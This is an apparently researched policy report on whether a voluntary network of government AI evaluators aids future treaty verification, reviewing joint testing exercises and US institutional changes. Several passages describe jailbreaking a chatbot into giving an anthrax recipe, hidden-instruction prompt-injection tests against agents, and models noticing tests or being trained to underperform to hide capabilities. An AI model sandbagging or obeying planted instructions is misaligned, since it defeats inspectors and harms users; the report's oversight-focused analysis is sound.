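# Do voluntary networks of government AI evaluators help or hinder later binding verification?

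## What the evaluator network does and what binding verification would require

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is a voluntary group through which ten governments test advanced AI models and compare their testing methods. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Joining gave members no new power over AI companies. A growing number of researchers and politicians want binding international rules on AI, with inspectors who have a right to check who obeys them. People disagree about whether the Network helps or hinders progress toward such a system, and much of the disagreement is about what the Network does and what inspectors would need.

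### Government bodies that test AI models

An evaluator institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The first grew out of a taskforce that Britain set up in April 2023. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic promised the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the taskforce could test their models before release, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took the name AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. The United States announced an institute in November 2023, and Japan followed early in 2024. Whittaker, summarising a study of these three institutes for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes them as technical bodies that have a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, focus on evaluations and lack regulatory powers.

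The evaluators differ a good deal in size. UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. Its American counterpart gets $10 million, about an eighth as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

That counterpart has changed names twice, so it is safer to call it "the US center". It began as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence"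 with "superintelligence", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). By 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The evaluator chooses a question, such as whether a model can find security holes in software without human help, then picks or builds tasks that help answer it, runs the model on them and scores the results. A model may fail a task when given one plain prompt but succeed with better instructions, extra tools and several attempts. Evaluators therefore put effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. They also read transcripts to catch broken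 runs, and they report how uncertain a score is.

How deeply evaluators can test a model depends on their access to it. With black-box access, they type in requests and read the replies, as any customer would. With white-box access, they can examine the model's inner workings, including its weights (the numbers set during training), and may also be able to retrain the model to see what it might do if others modified it.

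Even when evaluators have full access, their results need careful interpretation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, points out that changes in prompts can shift scores significantly and that no set of tests can anticipate every way a model might do harm. It also cites UK AISI's view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

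### The Network since 2024

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the Network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ten members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Italy and Germany had been possible members in May, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from CSIS, a Washington think tank, but neither joined. Membership was unchanged in July 2026. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since the launch, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, but have not joined. China's absence matters most for a treaty, because Scholefield and colleagues think an effective one would have to include both China and the United States.

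The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' founding text, its *Mission Statement* (2024), describes the Network as "a forum" and sets out four areas of work. Members plan to share research on the risks of advanced AI, build common practices for testing, develop shared ways of interpreting tests, and pass information and tools to countries in every region. The testing work "may include" joint exercises, in which several members run the same tests on the same models and compare results. Nearly every promise is qualified by "intend", "plan" or "as appropriate", and a member could skip every exercise without breaching the text. The text has no clause on access to models, no duty to report, no procedure for disputes and no penalty. It does not state its legal status, but it is fair to infer from this wording that it creates no legal duty.

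The United States was the network's first chair. When the members met in San Francisco for the launch, they had already completed a first joint test, on a Meta model, and had more than $11 million from governments and foundations for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST's fact sheet (2024).

A year later, at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members confirmed the present name, which dropped "safety" and added "measurement", and Britain became Network Coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, ministers and officials said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and stressed that people need to trust AI to adopt it.

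The Network's work since then fits its new name. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026), UK AISI, the Network's coordinator, reported that members agree that an evaluation needs a clear objective, that others should be able to repeat it, and that policymakers should be able to understand its report. Members had not settled how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. In July they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as advice for third-party evaluators. The guidance covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, improving elicitation, and keeping logs. Members plan to work next on tests of AI agents,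 which carry out long tasks on their own.

### The parts of binding verification

Binding verification means checking, under a legal duty that states have accepted, whether a state or developer obeys an agreed rule on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the usual reason for wanting it, which is that a government may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same, because limiting itself alone could leave it weaker. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could check on each other, and they assume that a state with ample resources may try to cheat.

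A binding verification regime has five parts: a rule, a declaration, access, a finding and a consequence. For example, a treaty's rule might forbid anyone to deploy a model above a set level of capability in biology unless safeguards block dangerous uses.

Nobody could check that rule as it stands. The parties would have to name a test and a score, say how much elicitation the tester must attempt, and define what counts as a safeguard. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) treat this step, turning a goal into a claim that someone can check, as a subject in its own right. One possible test, which Scholefield and colleagues take from the researcher Luca Righetti, is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon with a model's help. The result would be hard to dispute, but a trial takes much longer than an ordinary evaluation.

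Each state would then declare which models might fall under the rule, where they run and what safeguards they have. Most treaty proposals narrow the list with a threshold for training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds in international proposals from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Inspectors could compare the declaration with what they find. Hiding a model would also be a breach in itself, even before anyone had tested the model.

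Inspectors also need mandated access, meaning access they can require by law or treaty. Scher and Thiergart see three difficulties when one country evaluates another's model: the evaluator must be sure it is testing the real model and not a less dangerous copy, neither side must be able to steal the other's secrets, and the tests must work. For the first two, they suggest a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. This can help show that the model being tested is the one in use, but existing chips may not be secure against a determined state.

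Access would extend to buildings as well as models. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes routine visits to the largest facilities and inspections triggered automatically by unusual computing activity. The trigger is automatic because states have tended not to request inspections of a suspect backed by a great power.

Work under these conditions is adversarial testing of compliance, where the tester designs everything assuming that the inspected party may be hiding something. Red-teaming, in which evaluators attack a model with the developer's help to find its weak points, can use the same prompts, but it differs because the developer wants the tester to succeed.

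An evaluation report gives a score and a margin of error. Somebody must then apply the score to the rule and find that a party is compliant, that it is not, or that the evidence is too thin to tell. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, makes such a finding for each state roughly once a year, using the state's own reports, the agency's inspections and outside information.

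The last part of binding verification is a consequence for adverse findings. Scher and Thiergart treat enforcement as separate from verification, and strictly speaking it is, but a state has little reason to fear an adverse finding if it expects nothing to follow. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require governments to make a developer pause if the institutes judged its model's risk unacceptable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls the checking done by the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate indispensable, but notes that enforcement remains difficult when states are in conflict.

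The Network contributes to two of the five parts. Its work on objectives, benchmarks and elicitation would help negotiators write a testable rule, and its work on comparable scoring would help inspectors measure a model before they reach a finding. It has no declarations or consequences, its members do not rule on anyone's compliance, and it does not give them access to models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it held back from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The eight other members therefore did not receive it, and their membership gave them no claim to access.

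### The case that it helps and the case that it hinders

People who think the Network helps point to how long it takes to build an inspectorate. Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart survey need years of research before anyone could use them. Without agreed tests or experience of sharing results, governments negotiating a treaty during a crisis might decide not to sign, or might sign and then wait years for working inspections. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) supports the general point that early research and policy work can make a later agreement more likely by reducing its cost and the security worries it raises.

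Scholefield and colleagues go further and propose a treaty under which an international network of the institutes would oversee compulsory audits, with authority to have development paused. In their view, the British and American institutes' joint tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models show that public bodies can audit such systems and share what they learn. Komaitis argues in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026) that a government with no testers of its own has to rely for evidence on the companies it wants to regulate. Komaitis has doubts about a new global institution, but people who want one can use the same argument. An institution can also gain powers after it is set up. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty strengthened its role.

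Skeptics answer that early habits are hard to undo. For models whose weights are private, the institutes mostly rely on access that developers grant voluntarily, on terms they can change or end. Each successful test makes asking permission look more like the proper procedure, and an institute that wants to see a company's next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), think highly of UK AISI's record but note that it cannot compel a company to share anything and that its access has been under threat. On this view, the institutes' skills may not carry over to binding verification, since staff who have only worked alongside developers have no practice catching one that cheats.

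Skeptics also argue that a voluntary arrangement tends to make a binding one seem less urgent (the postponement effect). A minister under political pressure to regulate can point to the Network as proof that governments are already acting, and the pressure eases. Skeptics can also point to the official mission of the US center. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is to make voluntary agreements with developers and, abroad, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The Network's most important member therefore has instructions that could easily conflict with a binding regime.

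Published criticism has tended to have a narrower target than the Network. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator with power to compel access because UK AISI still depends on companies' cooperation. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British law. Both criticisms concern one country's arrangements, and the remedy for both would be to give testers more power. They count against the Network only if cooperation among institutes makes each one's weakness harder to fix, which may be true but needs separate evidence.

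### Compared with what?

Whether the Network helps or hinders later binding verification depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Governments would still have tested AI. Britain, the United States and Japan had institutes before the Network met. Two governments ran the joint tests that impressed Scholefield and colleagues, and they could have done so without the other eight. Only what the Network adds to this testing counts for or against it, and that may turn out to be modest.

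The Network could speed up or delay binding verification, and it could make that verification work better or worse. These effects may conflict. For example, ten governments could spend years refining tests that would make an eventual inspectorate excellent, while the same work makes creating one seem less urgent.

Recent events do not settle whether the Network helps or hinders binding verification. In October 2026 the British government proposed a legal clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). A supporter of the Network can say that three years of voluntary testing taught ministers which powers to ask for, while a skeptic can say that they would have asked in 2023 if there had been no voluntary testing. Both explanations fit the clause equally well. They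 also fit the call that Komaitis describes, in which leaders of more than 30 countries asked in September 2026 for mandatory testing before deployment.

That leaves two indirect kinds of evidence. One is the mechanism behind each supposed effect, which people can check step by step. For instance, shared test methods can serve a treaty only if they still work when the developer wants them to fail. The other is the record of comparable cases, such as older inspection regimes and voluntary schemes in other industries, where we can see whether binding rules followed. No such case matches AI closely. Model weights are much easier to copy than uranium, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a factory's emissions do not change because someone is measuring them.

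## Whether shared test methods would carry over to treaty inspection

The Network's three joint testing exercises, published between November 2024 and July 2025, are the best evidence on whether its methods could be used for treaty inspection. In them, separate institutes reached similar scores on the same model, at least after some joint debugging. But the institutes were partners who wanted their results to agree, and treaty inspectors would have to do more than score models.

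### The 2024 pilot

The first exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. Meta publishes its parameters, so anyone can test it without asking. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the tests in October and November 2024, with advice from other members. They used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. GSM8K has school maths problems, SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions with no answer, and MMMLU covers fourteen languages. The institutes knew that the first two were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they mainly wanted to see whether three teams would get the same score.

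The American, British and Singaporean teams all tested the model on GSM8K by showing it eight solved examples and asking it to reason step by step, but their scores at first differed by more than five percentage points. The teams swapped code and logs, read transcripts together and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they set different limits on reply length. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

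Under a treaty, a gap like this between three teams' results for the same model could decide whether a requirement applies. Suppose that GSM8K tested dangerous knowledge of biology, and that a treaty required special safeguards for any model scoring 95% or more. Under Singapore's first result, 89.9%, the model would be exempt. Under the American result, 96.4% give or take 0.5, it would need the safeguards. The British result, 94.8% give or take 0.6, would be inconclusive because its range, 94.2% to 95.4%, includes the threshold.

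A limit on reply length can lower a model's score. A model that reasons step by step gives its answer at the end, so if the limit is too short, the model may work out the right answer but run out of room to state it. The scoring software then marks the question wrong. If this happens on 63 questions in 1,000, the score falls by 6.3 points, the size of Singapore's correction. The margin of error doesn't reflect this problem, because it covers chance variation and not mistakes in the set-up.

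The results on SQuAD2.0 differed even more, and this time nobody had made a mistake. The American team scored the model at 82.7, Singapore's at 77.5 and Britain's at 73.3. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. If a treaty set a threshold of 80, it would have to state how much effort testers must make, or each side could choose the amount that suited it.

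Singapore AISI reports that the teams discussed pre-registration, which means writing down the method before the test begins, as a remedy. An inspectorate would need this more than the institutes did, because teams that debug until their results agree may stop looking for errors once they reach the number they expected, and a state accused of a breach would surely point this out.

### Ten languages and the problem of grading

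The second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards still work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists nine members as participants, all except the United States. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, from French and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes, privacy violations or theft of intellectual property, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Graders accepted a reply if it was relevant and did not enable harm.

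One model gave acceptable replies 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, but some gaps were large. In tests by Japan's institute, attacks that plant hostile instructions in a prompt succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Treaty inspectors could use this finding without changes, because safeguards that pass an English test may fail in the languages of other parties.

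Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and the other members mostly graded the replies, although Japan and Australia also repeated some tests on slightly different computing set-ups. Differences between institutes therefore came largely from how they judged the replies. The members also compared human graders with an AI judge, a separate model that grades replies. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese.

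For an inspector, whether an AI judge misses breaches or reports false ones matters more than how many errors it makes. In a set of 400 Japanese replies from one model, human graders found 81 unacceptable, and the AI judge caught 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. It never objected to a reply the humans had accepted. An inspector could probably trust such a judge when it reports a breach, but it would miss about half of the breaches or more.

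The human graders were not always consistent either. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Laws also differ between countries, so states would have to agree on what is illegal before they could share a test for help with illegal acts. Canada's institute noticed, for example, that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for piracy in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016.

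The exercise had a parallel strand on cybersecurity. Slides from Korea AISI list Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, among its tests.

### Agents in 2025

The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Network's largest so far. The same nine members took part. The United States again stayed out of the testing, although it sent a representative to the Vancouver meeting that accompanied publication, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The exercise did use the US center's version of Cybench.

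Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks asked for a crime outright, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone the user's data or money. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the smaller one in about 23%. Two AI judges disagreed with human graders on roughly a quarter of the runs. Even the larger model's score in English varies within the report, from 57.1% in Canada's chapter to 60% in France's. The two institutes may have differed in how they counted runs that nobody could assess.

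Britain led the cybersecurity strand. It ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also records. The three tested two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on the 40 tasks of Cybench and the 79 of an easier benchmark, Intercode. They first ran a common baseline, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the results.

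Most changes had little effect. The exception was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues shows that raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on Intercode by about 39% but hardly affected Model F. Their list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary for the public, repeats the error. This does little harm in a paper about methods, but a similar error in a compliance report would give the accused party a strong reason to reject the rest of the report.

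There were also problems with the test machines. A keyword search found signs of faults, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One task named the wrong file, and four out of ten attempts failed because of it. These faults may have made both models look weaker than they were, though more capable models might have worked around them.

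The cybersecurity results compare settings rather than institutes, so the 2024 pilot remains the clearest evidence that separate governments can reproduce each other's scores. But the pilot covered three governments, one model and some easy benchmarks. UK AISI's account of the Network's July 2026 meeting mentions no fourth exercise.

### What members have agreed on

Several lessons from the exercises went into the consensus document of February 2026. Its eight points include objectives, repeatability and readable reports. According to UK AISI, members also agreed that evaluators should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and choose settings to match. They also agreed that evaluators should check transcripts for faults even when resources are short, describe each evaluation separately, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different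 languages and cultures.

Members left five questions open. The most important for a treaty is whether an evaluation needs a risk model, an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Without one, negotiators would have no good reason to set a limit at one score rather than another. Members also had not decided what evaluators should prioritize when money is short, or how closely reports should follow a fixed template.

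NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the agreement a "preliminary consensus", links US participation in the Network to voluntary standards, and promises that the US will keep advocating for American interests. The document should not be read as a step toward binding rules, because governments can agree on how to measure something while disagreeing about whether to regulate it.

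*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is more detailed and partly resolves the problem the pilot found with SQuAD2.0. Under the guidance, evaluators should grade different models by the same criteria, but may prompt each model differently if they want its best performance. To avoid fooling themselves, they should refine their prompts on part of the questions, typically 70% to 80%, and report results only on questions they have kept aside.

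However, the guidance covers only automated tests that somebody else has already built. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not, and the interpretation of results. A treaty on dangerous capabilities would need most of these. The randomised bioweapon trial that Luca Righetti suggested is one such study, and an inspector would have to interpret results to compare a score with a legal limit. Members may cover these subjects later, starting with agents.

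### What else an inspector must establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the inspector's work into four tasks: confirming that declared models and their outputs were produced as the state claims, that these models have the properties the rule requires, that the known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody is hiding data centres or large collections of chips. The joint exercises gave members practice in only the second task, checking a model's properties.

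Testers can confirm which open-weight model they are running, because they can all download the same file and check that their copies match. If a model is closed, its developer keeps the weights private, so testers have to send requests to the developer's computers and trust that the right model is running.

In the joint exercises, one of the two agents in Singapore's strand was closed, as was one of the two AI judges. The other models under test were open-weight, as far as the published reports show. Seah and colleagues describe no special access to the closed models, and the tests needed only the black-box access that any customer has. The exercises therefore show that governments can jointly test a closed model already on the market, but not that they could get access to an unreleased model, examine its weights or continue after the developer withdrew consent.

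Even a cooperative tester can test the wrong model by mistake. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider may serve a degraded version, for instance one compressed to save money, and that testers may not notice this from overall scores. It recommends comparing results with the developer's reported scores and looking into large gaps. This is sensible among partners, but an inspector could not rely on it to confirm which model it was testing, because the developer would supply both the model and the score. None of the joint exercises tried the protected chip area that Scher and Thiergart suggest for this purpose.

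Checking computing power is even further from what the Network does, since nobody can tell from a test score how many calculations went into training a model. Scher and Thiergart describe a method closer to auditing. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors check the register, partly by re-running some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. They then work out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

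Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. In a 30-day month they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, of which inspectors confirm 6.9 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the remaining 300,000 chip-hours amount to about 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is far below a treaty limit of, say, 10<sup>25</sup>. But over a year the unconfirmed time adds up to 5.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and two data centres working together could just pass the limit. Scher and Thiergart worry about this kind of training, spread over many sites, and they think it would be hard to arrange computers that both sides trust.

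Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onward to rule out undeclared activity, because secret data centres may be hard to detect. Inspectors with physical access could start at once by visiting known sites, counting chips and installing cameras. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These three methods need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work, because accomplices in a violation may be few, loyal or good at lying.

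Evaluator institutes have no obvious advantage in this sort of work, which calls for chip engineers, auditors and intelligence officers. They could still help prepare for it. The same study lists them among possible funders of verification research and suggests pilot projects with them, though none of the three joint exercises was such a pilot.

The value of the Network's test methods to a treaty depends on what the treaty regulates. If states agreed only to limit the computing power used in training, inspectors would have little use for benchmarks or AI judges. If the treaty limited what a model can do, inspectors would need good tests. Scher and Thiergart think that many properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even with perfect security, because the science of evaluation is so young. The Network is working on that problem, which a treaty's negotiators would otherwise have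 to start on themselves.

### When the developer wants the test to fail

Inspectors could adopt much of the Network's practice with little change. Like the Network, they would want to fix their settings in advance, label each version of their code, keep full logs and report how uncertain a score is. These habits may matter even more in a dispute, because they would let a third party re-examine the evidence.

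The Network's advice on how much text to let an agent process during a test should carry over too, if negotiators write it as a procedure rather than a number. In the cybersecurity tests, members doubled this limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and saw almost no improvement. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models. The 2026 guidance refers readers to research by UK AISI in which higher limits raised success rates on hacking tasks. A treaty that fixed the limit at 2.5 million tokens would have gone out of date quickly. Negotiators could instead require inspectors to keep raising the limit until scores stop improving.

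Treaty inspectors would have to choose test questions differently. All three exercises drew largely on public benchmarks, and a developer can train a model on public questions, either to do well on a safety test or to do badly on a test of dangerous skills. According to the Network's guidance, private questions reduce the risk that models have seen them in training. But keeping questions secret conflicts with the members' agreement that others should be able to repeat an evaluation. An inspectorate might deal with this by depositing a sealed copy of the questions before the test and opening it only if someone disputes the result. Canada's institute has argued for a similar compromise in ordinary evaluations, in which evaluators explain their methods but withhold dangerous details.

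Inspectors would also have to interpret low scores differently from the institutes, which generally took a failure to mean that the model lacked the skill or that something was wrong with the set-up. A developer that must keep a model below a capability limit has a motive to produce failures, and it might train the model to underperform whenever it recognises a test. In at least seven of the English runs in Singapore's strand, the agents seemed aware that their surroundings were simulated. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that a model may have noticed a test without mentioning it.

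The transcripts that testers read to catch faults may not reveal that a model is hiding its skills. In the cybersecurity strand, Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, and one of those transcripts included the explanation that the task was probably too hard for its skills. There is no reason to doubt that explanation, but a model trained to hide its skills could easily produce the same transcript. An inspector would need other evidence to distinguish inability from concealment, such as the results of retraining the model to perform as well as it can. Retraining requires white-box access, which none of the exercises used on a closed model.

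Finally, it matters who supplies the test machines. The faults in the cybersecurity strand were accidents on systems that the institutes had set up themselves. If an inspection took place in the developer's data centre to keep the weights there, the developer could introduce similar faults deliberately and call them accidents. Both sides would need to examine the machines beforehand.

None of the joint exercises included anyone trying to deceive the testers. Members could run an exercise that does, using an open-weight model, without any company's permission. One institute would secretly alter the model or train it to underperform, and the others would try to detect the change. Seismologists held similar trials of their monitoring methods before the nuclear test ban. Negotiators would learn far more about inspection from the proposed exercise than from another comparison of scores between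 partners.

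## Whether the network builds lasting staff and trust between governments

The joint exercises gave the Network's members tested methods. A treaty would also need people who know how to apply them and governments that trust each other's results. Supporters expect the Network to help with both. Its effect on staffing looks small, because national governments pay the evaluators and can dismiss them. Its effect on trust is probably larger, but mostly among countries that already trusted each other.

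### What trained evaluators can do

In May 2026, four UK AISI experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. According to The Star, the same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, and the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The institute also measures attack skills directly, including with a test in which a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

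Many governments have no staff who could test an AI model. A regulator without such staff could order a company to hand over a model but would have little idea how to test it. UK AISI has the skills but no power to give orders. America's car-safety regulator has both the skills and the power. As ABC News points out, it crashes cars, publishes the results and sets national standards.

The US center has a similar range of skills to UK AISI. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six teams, which work on the security of AI agents, chemistry and biology, hacking, general capabilities, AI in everyday use, and partnerships with companies. The everyday-use team studies how much AI raises people's productivity on real tasks. The Network's 2026 guidance leaves out studies of how much a model helps people, among other subjects, so the center has experience that a treaty on dangerous capabilities could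 use.

It is less clear how much these evaluators know about how companies build their models. UK AISI reports "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times article republished in The Star states that UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies share some plans but withhold the training details, which an inspector would need to check compliance with a limit on training.

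### Money and pay

UK AISI has £66 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the US center's and its staff at more than three times, which would mean the center has a few dozen people. An Associated Press article carried by ABC News put the center's funding lower, at one-eighth of the institute's, mainly because it counted only the $10 million that Congress provides. The center also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so it has about $15 million this year. At the exchange rate in The Star's article, £66 million is about $88 million, or 5.9 times as much.

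IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the center would need $26 million a year to do a minimal version of the work the Trump administration has given it, and $84 million to do all of it. The administration has asked Congress to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has sponsored a bill on the center, thinks it will need close to $100 million (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). These sums are for keeping the American government informed about AI and don't include the chip registers or site visits that a treaty might require.

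Money also limits whom the institutes can hire. UK AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. IFP's cost model assumes a salary of $195,200 for the US center's technical staff, and IFP recommends using special pay rules to pay senior researchers more. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the center to attract them for "tours of duty", a phrase that some of UK AISI's staff also use.

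Short appointments bring in people who know the latest models, but they make an institute depend on constant hiring. A center of 40 people that lost a quarter of its staff each year and could not replace them would have about 13 left after four years. Research on verification takes years, so a hiring freeze could easily leave an institute without the people needed to finish it.

### The US center in 2026

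The US center was growing in December 2025, when ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reported that the center was looking for AI experts to help with seventeen tasks from the administration's AI plan. By 30 September 2026, the center's careers page listed all six of its teams as "not hiring at this time".

Its leadership was unstable for most of that period. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center, but he lost the post within four days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce official gave a milder account, saying the department had thanked Burns and changed its mind. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after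 three months. An official cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start. The head of NIST then became acting director, and the center still had no permanent leader in November.

The center also became much less able to communicate publicly about its work. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models.

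Politicians from both parties objected to the halt. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked that the center resume publishing because its findings help companies and researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Congressman Khanna, a Democrat, asked the commerce secretary to explain the halt and the leadership changes (Khanna, 2026).

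In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to a Reuters report that cited The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Together the two reports make a shift of control toward the White House likely, although at the end of September the center's careers page still listed it as reporting to the director of NIST.

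Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. That possibility would damage a treaty even if the White House never interfered, because a foreign government could not tell from outside whether it had. Others see an advantage in the move, since being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. They have a point, because Transformer reports that the center tested Anthropic's Mythos shortly before the government restricted it, but that its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision.

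An evaluator can be close to political leaders and still do credible work. UK AISI sits inside a government department, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, offers "direct lines to No. 10" as an attraction. But UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and outside experts could judge them. The US center has come under closer political control while publishing less, so outsiders have fewer ways to check its work.

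### Would a law protect the staff?

Neither institute has a statute that sets out its duties. Transformer argues that writing the US center into law would shield it from political influence and help it attract talent. Obernolte's bill would write the center into law and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026.

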